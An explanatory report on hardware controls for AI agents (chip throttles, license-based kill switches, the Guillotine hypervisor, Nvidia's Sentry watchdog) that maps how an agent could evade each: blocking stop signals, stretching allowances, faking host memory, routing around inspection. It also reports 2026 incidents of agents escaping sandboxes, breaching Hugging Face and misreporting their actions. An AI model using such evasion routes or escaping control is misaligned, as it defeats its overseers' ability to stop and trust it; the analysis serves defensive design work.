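An adversary might also leave the throttle in place and adapt to it. Ma and Forzani argued that a model could gain little by rewriting its programs for the restricted chip, because the programs they tested already adjust to the hardware. This is reasonable, but they did not try writing programs for the throttled chip. A test that gave engineers or a coding agent a few weeks to recover the lost speed would be more convincing.

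The decode results could also change with longer texts. Ma and Forzani estimated the effect on a whole model by combining its main operations. One of these, attention, relates each new token to the text so far. In decode, the latency throttle slowed attention much less than it slowed matrix multiplications, but this made little difference to the total because attention took up a small share of the time. They simulated texts of at most 4,096 tokens, and found that attention's running time grows in proportion to text length. Agents often work with texts many times longer, so attention would take up more of the total time and the latency throttle would probably slow them by less than 80 percent. Ma and Forzani also expect the exact figures to differ on GPUs newer than the 2020 A100, but think the general pattern will hold.

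Even if the figures carry over, a throttle only slows an agent down. An agent at a fifth of its normal speed can still send a stolen file, and a group of agents can compensate by using five times as many chips if some of them have no throttle. The throttle is therefore best suited to threats that need a lot of computing over a long time, where the extra hours would let people investigate.

### Getting the message to the switch

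Ma and Forzani treat detection and enforcement as separate problems and suggest two ways to connect them. A classifier on the chip could judge the model's behavior and set the throttle directly. This would need no outside signal, but it depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a cryptographically protected command, as in Forzani's kill switch. They acknowledge that an AI or a person may try to intercept or block the command. Cryptography lets the chip reject forged commands, but it doesn't prevent a real one from being blocked.

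Even a non-bypassable switch can have this weakness, because it stays open until a command closes it. A designer can check for the weakness by deleting the monitored software and everything it could take over, instead of the switch, from the graph of the system and seeing whether the monitor can still reach the switch. In Forzani's covert scheme it can't, because some program on the host has to accept the sentences, decode them and write the result to memory. An agent in control of the host could block even well-disguised sentences by no longer accepting text from outside. A separate wire from the monitor to the chip would pass the test, though someone could still disable it by cutting the wire.

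Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) had already proposed a design that avoids this problem. Petrie was mainly concerned with stolen or smuggled chips. These may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet, so nobody can reliably send them an "off" signal. His design is a deadman's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

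Each switch, which Petrie calls a security block, keeps a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and each operation the block permits reduces it by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. To get more, the block generates a nonce, a single-use random number, and sends it to the authorizer through the chip's owner. If the authorizer agrees, it signs a license for that nonce with a private key. The block checks the signature with a public key hardwired into its circuits, then increases the allowance. An old license can't be reused because the next request has a different nonce. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any previous license is at most about one in 10²⁵.

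The software that carries these messages doesn't have to be trustworthy. If an agent changes a license, the signature no longer matches, and if it blocks the license, the chip runs out of allowance and stops. With a stop signal, an agent could keep running by blocking the message. Petrie's design also doesn't need to disguise anything. The chip stores only a public key, which can check licenses but not create them, so taking the chip apart reveals no secret. Forzani's chip stores the same key that creates the triggers, so anyone who extracted it could produce valid triggers.

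Petrie also takes physical attacks much more seriously. The main adversary he considers is a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Such a project could concentrate its attack on a single switch, so he would put thousands of security blocks on each chip, each responsible for a small but essential task such as adding numbers or directing data. The attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the work they do. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Forzani's circuit has about as many transistors as one or two of these blocks, and much of the extra circuitry in Petrie's design is there to resist people with laboratory equipment.

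A program could still bypass Petrie's design if it found a way to compute using only parts of the chip that no block controls. He proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for calculations and data, but nobody can do this properly until the layout is finished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of such proposals, calls Petrie's the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch but describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical".

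### What failing closed costs

A chip that can't run without a license will sometimes stop during legitimate use. If the connection to the authorizer breaks, licenses stop arriving. If somebody destroys every copy of the private key, the chips stop permanently. A manufacturing fault in the security blocks could also disable an otherwise working chip. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so after a power cut a data center would need new licenses before it could do any work. Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in several places, and sending licenses by satellite or carrying them in on storage devices if the network fails.

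He also suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to repair a connection. But a longer license lets a dangerous system run for longer after the authorizer stops renewing it. A chip that needed permission every second would stop within about a second of a refusal, but a one-second network fault would stop it too. A chip with a one-day license could keep working through a fault lasting hours, but an AI that had escaped control could keep running on it for most of a day. A license of a few days may be acceptable for a smuggled chip but far too long for an agent that is breaking into another company's computers.

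How long a license can safely last depends on how early somebody notices a problem. When OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, OpenAI had no warning in time. It has since said, according to Axios, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, and the authorizer had immediately stopped renewing, a one-day license would have expired just in time, but most plans should not count on that much warning.

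Petrie's allowance also counts operations rather than hours, so an agent could make it last longer by working slowly. An allowance meant to last one day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed. A clock inside each block could prevent this, but the block would then depend on a time source that an attacker might try to slow down.

A chip could combine the two approaches, using a stop signal to halt the agent quickly and an expiring license as a backup. If someone blocked the signal, the agent could keep running only until its license expired. The drawbacks of failing closed would remain, but operators could choose a longer license than if it were their only protection.

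Either approach gives somebody outside the data center the power to turn off its chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* strongly objects, calling a kill switch in a chip "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and comparing it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that customers trust, and it put its own limiter on graphics cards in 2021. Still, the security concern is real, because an attacker who took over the authorizer's system could shut down every chip that depended on it. Sharma's newspaper column *'Kill switch'* argues that chips a manufacturer can disable remotely also threaten the sovereignty of the countries that buy them.

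In response, Petrie proposes splitting control of the key so that several independent parties must cooperate to issue a license. This makes the key harder to steal, but if all the parties must agree, any one of them can shut down the chips by doing nothing. A majority rule would reduce that risk but let a majority overrule the rest. Ansari notes that people have proposed sharing authority between jurisdictions in this way but have not worked out the details.

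Another difficulty is time, because new AI chips take years to design and manufacture, and more years to replace the ones already in use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) therefore describes a firmware version that some existing chips might support within a year. Those chips would need to verify their firmware, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all of these features. Like the hardware version, the firmware version would disable a chip that had no unused license, but a physical attacker would need to defeat it in far fewer places. Petrie thought such attacks might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

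## Guillotine: separate processor cores for the model and its supervisor

The Princeton kill switch and Petrie's licenses act on the GPU and leave the rest of the server to whatever software controls it. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes redesigning the server so that an AI model and the software that supervises it run on different processor cores. The design is meant to guard against the deployed model, which might escape by accident or on purpose, study its sandbox to find a way out, or try to make itself more intelligent without limit.

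The Guillotine paper uses the word "hypervisor", which normally means software for running virtual machines, to cover four layers: special circuits, supervising software, switches that physically disconnect the machine, and laws that make companies use the system. The paper was presented at a workshop on operating systems and reports no prototype or measurements.

### Two sets of cores

On an ordinary server, a hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same cores. The processor stops a guest from reading the hypervisor's data directly, but the hypervisor still leaves traces in the caches and in the circuits that predict what a program will do next. By timing its own operations, a guest can sometimes work out what the hypervisor was doing. A model could use such a leak, called a side channel, to learn how its sandbox works.

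Guillotine's model cores run only the model's code once the machine has started, and its hypervisor cores run only the supervisor. The supervisor has separate caches and main memory, and no wires lead to them from the model cores. Wires from the hypervisor cores to the model cores let a hypervisor core pause a model core, inspect and change its registers, advance it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or cut its power. While a model core is paused, the supervisor can also read and rewrite its memory.

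This arrangement avoids the Princeton design's difficulty in getting a message to the switch. The stop command travels over a dedicated wire, and no program on the model cores can intercept it.

The supervisor can also lock the circuit that determines which parts of the model's memory contain executable code. The model then can't add or change code, which Mickens and colleagues intend as a barrier to self-improvement. This optional lock has a gap, though. If the approved software includes an interpreter, such as Python's, the model can write a new program as text and have the interpreter run it. The processor treats that text as data, so the lock doesn't apply. AI agents routinely write and run Python, so an operator would have to move that work to another machine or accept the gap.

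### One request, out and back

Suppose the model needs a record from a database on another machine. The supervisor has given the model a port, which is permission to use one device, in this case a network card. The port corresponds to an address in memory that the model and the supervisor share.

1. The model's code puts its request in the shared memory and writes to the port's address.
2. This triggers an interrupt, a signal that makes a hypervisor core attend to the request. A circuit limits how many interrupts get through, so the model can't paralyze the supervisor with a flood of them.
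3. The hypervisor core reads the request and can log it. If the request seems reasonable, the core operates the network card itself.
4. The supervisor opens an encrypted connection to the database. Its digital certificate, signed by an AI regulator, warns the other machine that a potentially dangerous model is behind the connection. Guillotine supervisors refuse connections from each other, so that models can't work together to improve themselves.
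5. The reply arrives at the network card. The supervisor can inspect it before placing it in the shared memory and interrupting the model core, which then reads it.

The model cores can reach the network, disks, and GPUs only through the hypervisor cores. Many commercial servers give a virtual machine direct access to part of a network card because it is faster, but Guillotine forbids this.

The shared memory is the most exposed part of the design. A malicious model could submit a harmless request, wait for the supervisor to approve it, and swap in a different one before the supervisor acts. The usual defense is to copy the request into private memory, then check and use only the copy. A malformed request might also exploit a bug in the supervisor code that reads it. Separating the cores in hardware can't prevent either attack, so the supervisor's software still has to be correct.

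### Proving the supervisor correct

In an ordinary server, every core has a physical route to all of the main memory, and a table records which parts each virtual machine may use. This protects memory only if the hypervisor fills in the table correctly, nobody tampers with it, and the processor checks it on every access. Anderson's Honeywell computer failed to meet the last condition. A Guillotine model core has no physical route to the supervisor's memory, so protecting that memory doesn't depend on a check that could be skipped.

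The missing wires also simplify the supervisor, which doesn't need to maintain those tables, emulate interrupts for its guests or divide a core's time among them. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* called this simplification the most valuable idea in the Guillotine paper. Edera, which sells hypervisors, was skeptical of much of the rest.

A smaller supervisor is easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Mickens and colleagues want formal verification for Guillotine, and one of their precedents is seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core). *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The team proved that the C code behaves exactly as specified, using software that checks every logical step. Later proofs cover the machine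 code in some configurations. They also show that the kernel stops one application from changing another's data, interfering with its resources or reading its information without authorization.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code since the team completed the first proof in 2009. People have found defects in versions that the proofs don't cover, including versions for multiple cores and for Intel's virtualization features. Guillotine doesn't use such virtualization features, but a large server would probably need several hypervisor cores. Guillotine's designers could run a separate copy of seL4 on each core, or start from mC2, a verified multicore kernel that Mickens and colleagues also cite.

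seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware must behave as it is modeled in the proofs and must not have been tampered with. About 340 lines of Arm assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. Guillotine's separate caches would close many of these, but an AI model could still measure how long the supervisor takes to answer.

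The assumption about devices is the hardest one for Guillotine to meet. Network cards and GPUs use direct memory access, which lets them read and write main memory without going through the processor. A misbehaving device could therefore overwrite the kernel, which the seL4 proofs assume doesn't happen. For the proofs to carry over, someone must also verify the drivers that control these devices. Guillotine's supervisor exists largely to operate GPUs and network cards, and a modern GPU driver is far larger than seL4. A filter could restrict which memory each device can reach, but its protection would depend on a correct table of permissions.

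Mickens and colleagues admit that formal verification is very laborious but think the danger justifies the effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests that a lightweight hypervisor for AI could be formally verified, but warns that security may reduce performance. AI agents may make verification less laborious. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) is about using them to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. But a proof needs a precise specification, and nobody has one for a "reasonable" request, so engineers could prove that the supervisor checks every request without proving that it recognizes the harmful ones.

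### Six levels of isolation

A misbehavior detector, whose workings Mickens and colleagues leave open, watches the model's traffic and its internal state. If it raises an alarm, a control console with its own wires to the hypervisor cores can change the model's isolation level:

1. **Standard.** The model can use its ports under the normal rules.
2. **Probation.** The supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs.
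3. **Severed.** The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that the supervisor can examine them.
4. **Offline.** All cores lose power, including the supervisor's, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables. Staff can reconnect them later.
5. **Decapitation.** The system also damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation.** Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the equipment around them.

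From the fourth level on, isolation no longer depends on the supervisor's software. The fourth level, offline, cuts the model off completely, and the last two levels mainly make it harder to bring it back online.

The supervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but can't relax it. Seven administrators control the console. Five must agree to relax the isolation, but only three to tighten it. To gain more freedom, a model would have to manipulate five administrators. It would need the same number to block a restriction, because any three it hadn't manipulated could still impose one. The drawback is that three corrupt or mistaken administrators can shut down the service. They could also have the data center destroyed, because the same voting rule applies to immolation. Requiring more votes for the two destructive levels would reduce safety only slightly, since three votes would still be enough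 to take the model offline.

The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, called heartbeats, and the machine goes offline if either side stops receiving them. The design fails closed, so a model that jammed the connection would only shut itself down. But a model that took over the supervisor could keep sending heartbeats, so they reveal a failed supervisor more reliably than a compromised one.

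These switches work only on Guillotine's own machines, so they cannot stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that shutting down a rogue AI requires tracing the harm to it, finding the hardware it runs on and the people responsible, and having some way to force that hardware off. Guillotine provides the last of these for the machines it controls.

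### Laws that require the machine

A company can avoid all of these hardware safeguards by running its model on an ordinary server. Mickens and colleagues therefore want governments to require Guillotine-style machines for the models that European law classes as posing systemic risk. Even free, convenient sandboxes may go unused; *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents don't run one.

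Regulators would inspect source code and use attestation to check that a live model was running on approved hardware and software. They would also visit in person, much as inspectors do under nuclear weapons treaties, to examine the kill switches and tamper-resistant enclosures. Such enclosures matter even more to FlexHEG, a proposal built around a sealed processor. Inspectors would have to look for added equipment as well as damage, because a model might persuade a technician to install something. Companies that complied could receive some protection from liability if their model caused harm anyway.

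Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, described the idea behind Guillotine as a response to AI safety policies that lack robust technical enforcement. Legislation still tends not to specify the technical mechanism. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, point out that the EU's AI Act calls for regulatory sandboxes without specifying how to build them. They built one from existing Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, but designed it for an adversary who plants malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, a much weaker threat than a hostile model. In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to aicentral, in *Thinking Outside the Box*, the bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models. A company might meet that requirement with software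 alone.

### What mediation would cost

Mickens and colleagues say Guillotine needs special support in the silicon. *Governed MCP* (2026) misreads the design when it describes it as one for commodity hardware, with custom chips as a later step. Until someone makes a chip with that support, Guillotine's overhead has to be estimated from other systems.

The closest design to Guillotine is *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), which puts an agent and its supervisor in two virtual machines on one computer. The agent can reach files and the network only through the supervisor's machine. Arm's security features protect each machine from the other and from the host. Trusted firmware enforces this protection through permissions, so the wires that Guillotine removes are still there. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and concede that some side channels may remain.

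They tested the system on a small development board because processors with the required Arm features were not yet available. On 12 agent tasks, each repeated six times, supervision raised the average time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7 percent. This figure is rough because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run, and the disk-heavy tasks finished slightly faster under supervision. The slowdown was small largely because the agent spent most of its time waiting for a language model. The computer's own share of the work took 33 percent longer, and the connection between the two machines carried 51 to 70 percent less data per second than the ordinary arrangement.

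The result suggests that a supervisor can check an agent's files and messages with fairly little overhead. It doesn't show how much overhead Guillotine's more ambitious requirement would add, because the language model ran on OpenAI's servers and no GPU traffic passed through the supervisor. Edera argued in its reply that the supervisor could become a serious bottleneck for work that needs fast access to GPUs.

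In Airlock, a signal from one virtual machine to the other and back took about 9.9 microseconds. If a model sent its GPU 1,000 commands to produce one token and had to wait that long for each, the delay would add about 9.9 milliseconds per token. A model that normally produced 50 tokens a second would slow to about 33, before counting the time needed to inspect the commands. Sending the commands in batches would remove most of the delay, but the supervisor would have to judge each batch as a whole.

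Large models pose a harder problem because they are spread over several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over direct links at hundreds of gigabytes per second. Mickens and colleagues don't discuss these links. Routing all that data through the hypervisor cores would probably make the model too slow to be useful, but keeping the links would let the GPUs communicate without the supervisor seeing it. A designer could treat the group of GPUs as a single monitored system and check only what enters and leaves it. That would still control the model's contact with the outside world, provided that no GPU had its own network connection. But the supervisor could no longer follow each step of the model's computation, which Mickens and colleagues wanted it to do so that it could catch dangerous outputs before the model produces them.

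### The detector, the staff and the chip maker

Guillotine's trusted computing base includes its chips, supervisor, physical switches and misbehavior detector. Mickens and colleagues plan for a small, verified supervisor, but they place the detector inside its software. A detector good enough to judge a powerful model may be a large neural network, which nobody knows how to verify. The detector also has to read material that the adversary wrote. It would be safer to isolate the detector from the rest of the supervisor, as seL4 is designed to do with untrusted components. A model that fooled or captured the detector could then obtain a wrong verdict but couldn't take over the network card.

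The administrators vote because they are only partly trusted, but there is no comparable check on the chip maker. Leaving a wire out of the design protects the supervisor only if the manufactured chip also lacks it. Attestation can't establish that, because a chip with a hidden connection could sign the same statement as one without. Mickens and colleagues propose regular inspections for tampering, but these would mostly catch changes made after the chip left the factory.

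Edera also questioned whether the threat was realistic and compared the burning data center to science fiction. Events have weakened that objection. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens recalled hearing similar criticism only a year before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. Edera's objection that a model may do harm through channels its supervisor allows, without ever escaping, is stronger.

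The OpenAI incident was partly of this kind. According to aicentral, the sandbox's only route out was an internal service that fetched software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, broke into it, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. If OpenAI had run those models on Guillotine and allowed them to use the same service, the attack could have begun with requests to a permitted address. Separate cores would have protected the supervisor, its logs and its power to stop the models, but not the library service, which lay beyond the supervisor. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) therefore recommends treating such services as security boundaries themselves. Without that, stopping the attack would have depended on the detector recognizing a malicious request for a software library.

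## Nvidia Sentry: a watchdog on the path between agent and model

Guillotine would need new chips, but Nvidia already sells hardware that can do part of the same job. In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories left their test environments and reached real systems. Nvidia's post *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (28 September 2026) cited these incidents as the reason for combining a software sandbox, OpenShell, with a hardware watchdog, Sentry. On 21 October, Nvidia announced a fuller design, the OpenShell Reference Architecture.

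Nvidia says Sentry sits on a server's only path to the AI model. If so, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox still can't reach its model without Sentry's permission. That would be strong control, because the model makes the agent's decisions. But an agent can also do things that don't need the model, and Sentry has to stop those in other ways.

### Where the agent, the model and the watchdog run

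An agent needs a model and a harness, an ordinary program that sends text to the model and carries out the commands in its replies. In Nvidia's design, the model runs on Rubin GPUs, while the harness and its tools run on Vera CPUs, usually in a different server.

Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a separate processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic. The BlueField-4 is practically a second computer inside the server. According to WWT, a company that resells and installs Nvidia's systems, it has 64 processor cores, 128 GB of memory and its own 512 GB drive.

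OpenShell, the first line of defense, permits nothing by default and then grants access to particular files, networks, tools and credentials, as Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes. The harness and everything it launches start inside the sandbox. If an agent creates subagents, each gets its own sandbox with limits it can't exceed. Nvidia contrasts this with sandboxes that an agent calls like any other tool, and argues that a control isn't effective if the agent can decline to use it. This is Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked.

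OpenShell can meet that requirement against an agent with ordinary rights, but not against one that has taken over the operating system, which is the case Sentry is for. Nvidia claims that attackers who control the host "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies BlueField enforces, because BlueField's security functions run isolated from the host.

Isolation directly supports only part of this claim. A separate processor with separate memory makes it hard for the host to tamper with Sentry, but whether the host can bypass Sentry depends on what other routes lead out of the server. The isolation also depends on the operator choosing the right settings. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a deployment guide for the older BlueField-3, has administrators install the card in "Zero-Trust mode".

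### One request through Sentry

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a complaint, and its harness sends the text to the model, which chooses the next step.

Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026) describes the first stop, a gateway on the DPU called DOCA Tower. Nvidia built it on Envoy, an open-source program that relays network traffic. The harness addresses its message to the model and needs no information about Tower. The message is encrypted, but according to the AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's post, the encrypted connection ends at Tower. Tower can therefore read the message before forwarding it over a second connection.

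Without decryption, Sentry could monitor only who was communicating and how much. But decryption gives Tower access to passwords and customer records, which makes it a valuable target. Some outside services may also refuse a connection that a gateway opens on the agent's behalf. Exempting those services from inspection would create the same kind of gap as the exemptions for printing and backup in KSOS.

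Tower then checks the request against rules in Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that returns "allow" or "deny". Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry also verifies identity and can control access to data, tools and other services. The shop might let the refund agent consult one model and look up orders, but not open the payroll database. People can read and test such rules, but the rules block only actions that someone thought to forbid.

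Tower can read a message but can't verify which program sent it, so malicious software that had stolen the refund agent's password could pose as the agent. To prevent this, Sentry also inspects the server's memory with a component called DOCA Argus. Argus identifies the server's version of Linux, locates the operating system's internal records, and reconstructs which programs, containers, files and connections are active. (A container packages a program with everything it needs to run.) It also computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each running program and compares it with the expected one. Tower can then accept requests only from approved, unmodified software.

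Argus provides weaker evidence than Tower. Nvidia calls the host's memory the authoritative source of truth about the system's activity, which is reasonable while the operating system is intact. But software that controls the whole host can also write to that memory, so it could falsify the records before Argus reads them, even though it couldn't rewrite Argus itself. Tower is harder to mislead in this way because an agent has to send a real message to get an answer from the model.

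The fingerprints also share a gap with Guillotine's lock on executable code, because an approved Python interpreter has the same fingerprint whatever script it runs. Argus might still detect an unusual command, file or connection.

An operator can also add AI models that classify the agent's messages and look for changes in its behavior. Tower can hold each message until a classifier approves it, or let the message through while the classifier examines a copy. Holding messages slows the agent down, but if the classifier only examines a copy, its alarm may come too late. Faster classifiers make holding messages more practical, even if they are no more accurate. In a press release of 1 December 2026, Nvidia reported that in its own tests a CrowdStrike security model processed input up to 20 times faster on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX hardware than on existing systems.

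If the request passes, Tower sends it to the model and can inspect the reply in the same way. This gives Sentry a chance to prevent harm. If the model replied with a command to email the customer list to a stranger, Tower could withhold the reply, so the harness would never receive the command.

Sentry can also quarantine an agent that breaks the rules. WWT describes doing this on the DPU by stopping the agent's network activity or refusing it access to files. Nvidia's October press release says that if an agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". The release gives no test conditions for this figure, and there seems to be no independent measurement as of December 2026.

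The time taken to detect a theft also matters. If a classifier took two seconds to recognize a theft and the DPU then cut the connection in five milliseconds, the agent would have had just over two seconds to send data. At 10 gigabits per second, a small part of BlueField-4's 800, it could send 2.5 gigabytes in that time. Withdrawing permission from outside also takes longer. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that companies can use a ServiceNow product to revoke an agent's access "within seconds".

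Sentry keeps its records on the DPU in a form that reveals tampering, which is useful because, according to Nvidia, some of the agents that escaped in 2026 misreported what they had done. Nvidia also claims that Sentry increases the number of agents a system can run by up to 20 percent, presumably because the DPU takes over work from the CPU. If the figure is right, operators have less reason to switch Sentry off, but it too comes only from Nvidia.

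### What an agent can do without the path

Nvidia makes two different claims about the path in the same post. It says that BlueField-4 sits on "the node's only path to the model", where a node is a server, and that Sentry controls "the agent's only path to the model". The first claim could be true without the second. An agent that copied its harness and password to a server without a BlueField could try to call the model from there. To block such calls, the servers that run the model would have to reject requests that had not passed through Sentry.

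The agent might also do without its usual model and run a smaller one on its own CPU. WWT says that a Vera processor can read up to 1.2 terabytes of memory per second. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, occupies 8 GB. It has to read nearly all of this for every token, so the memory could support at most:

> 1,200 GB per second ÷ 8 GB per token = 150 tokens per second

Such a model would be much less capable than a frontier model, but it could continue a simple plan. The agent would first have to obtain a copy, and Tower or Argus might detect the download or the unapproved program. The architecture also extends to desktop machines such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, where the agent and its usual model can run on the same computer, so their messages don't have to cross a network.

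Code that is already running doesn't need a model either. Suppose the refund agent has written a script that deletes order records one at a time. If Sentry blocks only the agent's connection to the model, the agent gets no new decisions, but the script keeps deleting records. Sentry has to stop the script through the DPU's other controls, which cover some routes better than others.

| What the agent or its code does | Route | What Sentry or the DPU can do |
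|---|---|---|
| Asks the model for its next step | Ethernet through the DPU | Read and block messages |
| Sends data to an outside service | Ethernet through the DPU | Read and block messages |
| Uses files on networked storage | Usually through the DPU | Check each request |
| Exchanges data with other servers in the cluster | SuperNICs, which are separate network adapters | Set rules for the adapters to enforce |
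| Exchanges data between GPUs in a rack | NVLink, which connects GPUs directly | Not inspect the traffic in transit |
| Computes in the server's own memory | None | Watch through Argus |

According to Nvidia's documentation, the SuperNICs carry traffic within the cluster, but the DPU controls it. A feature called BlueField Astra lets the DPU program the SuperNICs over dedicated connections that the host can't use. Nvidia says this gives the DPU control of all network traffic to and from the server. The SuperNICs can block forbidden destinations, and the host can't change those rules, but this doesn't mean that Tower reads each message.

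WWT adds that neither NVLink traffic nor traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network that some training clusters use, crosses a DPU. Argus can still gather some information about InfiniBand traffic from the server's memory. WWT developed its security services for these products with Nvidia, so it has little reason to exaggerate such gaps.

Even with these gaps, an agent may have no way out. NVLink connects GPUs within a rack, so data that travels over it still has to leave the rack through some server's DPU or SuperNIC. If the operator treats all these devices together as the safeguard, and they all enforce the same rules, removing them from the graph would leave no network path to the outside. But if one server had looser rules than the others, data from the whole rack could leave through it.

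Storage may become a bigger exception. When files reach a server through its DPU, the DOCA Vault component can check which program is asking for which file. However, Head Topics' *Nvidia Shifts AI Storage to ConnectX SuperNICS for Better Speed*, a secondhand account from December 2026, says that a new Nvidia design moves storage traffic to SuperNICs in a server with eight GPUs and one BlueField-4 DPU. Each GPU needs at least 35 gigabytes (280 gigabits) per second from storage to stay busy, so all eight need at least 2,240 gigabits per second, nearly three times what the DPU can carry.

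If this account is right, operators of such servers have a strong commercial reason to route data around the device that inspects it. The DPU could still program the SuperNICs, but Vault runs its checks on the BlueField itself, so Nvidia would need another way to check access to individual files.

Computation inside the server is the hardest effect for Sentry to stop. Nvidia says Sentry "stops" an agent, but the two measures WWT describes act on the network and storage, not on the CPU. OpenShell could end the program, unless the agent had already taken over the operating system. But if the quarantine worked as described, code that kept running could do little harm beyond its own server, because it couldn't reach the network or any networked files.

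Like Guillotine, Sentry could miss harm done through permitted requests. If the refund agent tried to send money to a fraudster, Sentry would block the payment only if it had a suitable rule, such as a limit on the amount, or a classifier that detected the fraud.

### The DPU as a way in

A device that can read a server's memory to protect it can also be used to attack it. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium showed how outsiders could exploit this kind of access, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. The researchers tampered with the weights, the numbers that determine a model's answers, on an Nvidia computing platform. One altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. In another test, the tampering greatly raised the probability a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attack took less than a minute, and users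 saw no sign of it.

An attacker generally needs access to a network that reaches either the server's DPU or its baseboard management controller, the kind of component that let the agent bypass the guard in the four-node example. Certain security protections must also be off. The management controller is a realistic target because security researcher HD Moore had disclosed several vulnerabilities in such controllers that summer.

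Nvidia replied that it found nothing in the scenarios that the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered it fundamentally the same as other attacks that use a device's direct access to memory. His view partly supports Nvidia's point that the method isn't new, but it also means operators have to take the risk seriously.

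CNN's account doesn't describe an attack on Sentry. Eclypsium, which is working with Nvidia to make the controls effective, said Nvidia's new platform offers more security monitoring. But it said the controls' effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used".

Nvidia's isolation claim covers only an attacker who starts on the host and tries to reach the DPU. In Eclypsium's research, the attacker comes from the network and uses the DPU to reach the host. An agent confined to one server should have no access to the management network, but one that has spread to other machines, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face breach, might find a way onto it. If it then took control of the DPU, it would control both the server and the watchdog.

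The memory protections that Nvidia recommends also need careful settings, because Argus depends on reading the host's memory. One solution is to let the DPU read the areas that Argus needs but not write to the memory that holds the model's weights. That would prevent this kind of tampering and leave the inspection working, but an attacker who had captured the DPU could still read whatever Argus could read. A company that installs a DPU as a watchdog therefore has to protect the card, and the network that manages it, at least as well as the servers it monitors.

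### One supplier and a reference design

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia") points out that one company supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that watches them. One practical advantage is that Nvidia can connect the DPU directly to the server's other parts. According to WWT, the BlueField-4 uses Arm's Neoverse V2 cores while the Vera CPU uses Nvidia's own Olympus cores, so a flaw in one design won't necessarily exist in the other.

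But Nvidia remains in the trusted computing base of both the agent's server and its watchdog, so a stolen signing key or a faulty update might affect both at once. Nvidia has made this kind of mistake before, when it accidentally released a signed driver without the full mining limiter. It also has a commercial interest in how people judge Sentry. In its September post, Nvidia acknowledged the debate over the pace of agent development, then argued for faster work on safety. A product that appears to make escaped agents controllable supports that position, which is a good reason to want outside tests.

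Sentry is also part of a reference design that server makers and data centers can follow in whole or in part. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, Sentry requires supported hardware, whereas OpenShell can run on other companies' processors. A company could therefore adopt OpenShell without Sentry and have no separate hardware monitoring its agents. Even with Sentry, Nvidia's claim about the only path between agent and model applies to the reference design, so each data center has to make sure that its own cables, adapters and exemptions match that design.

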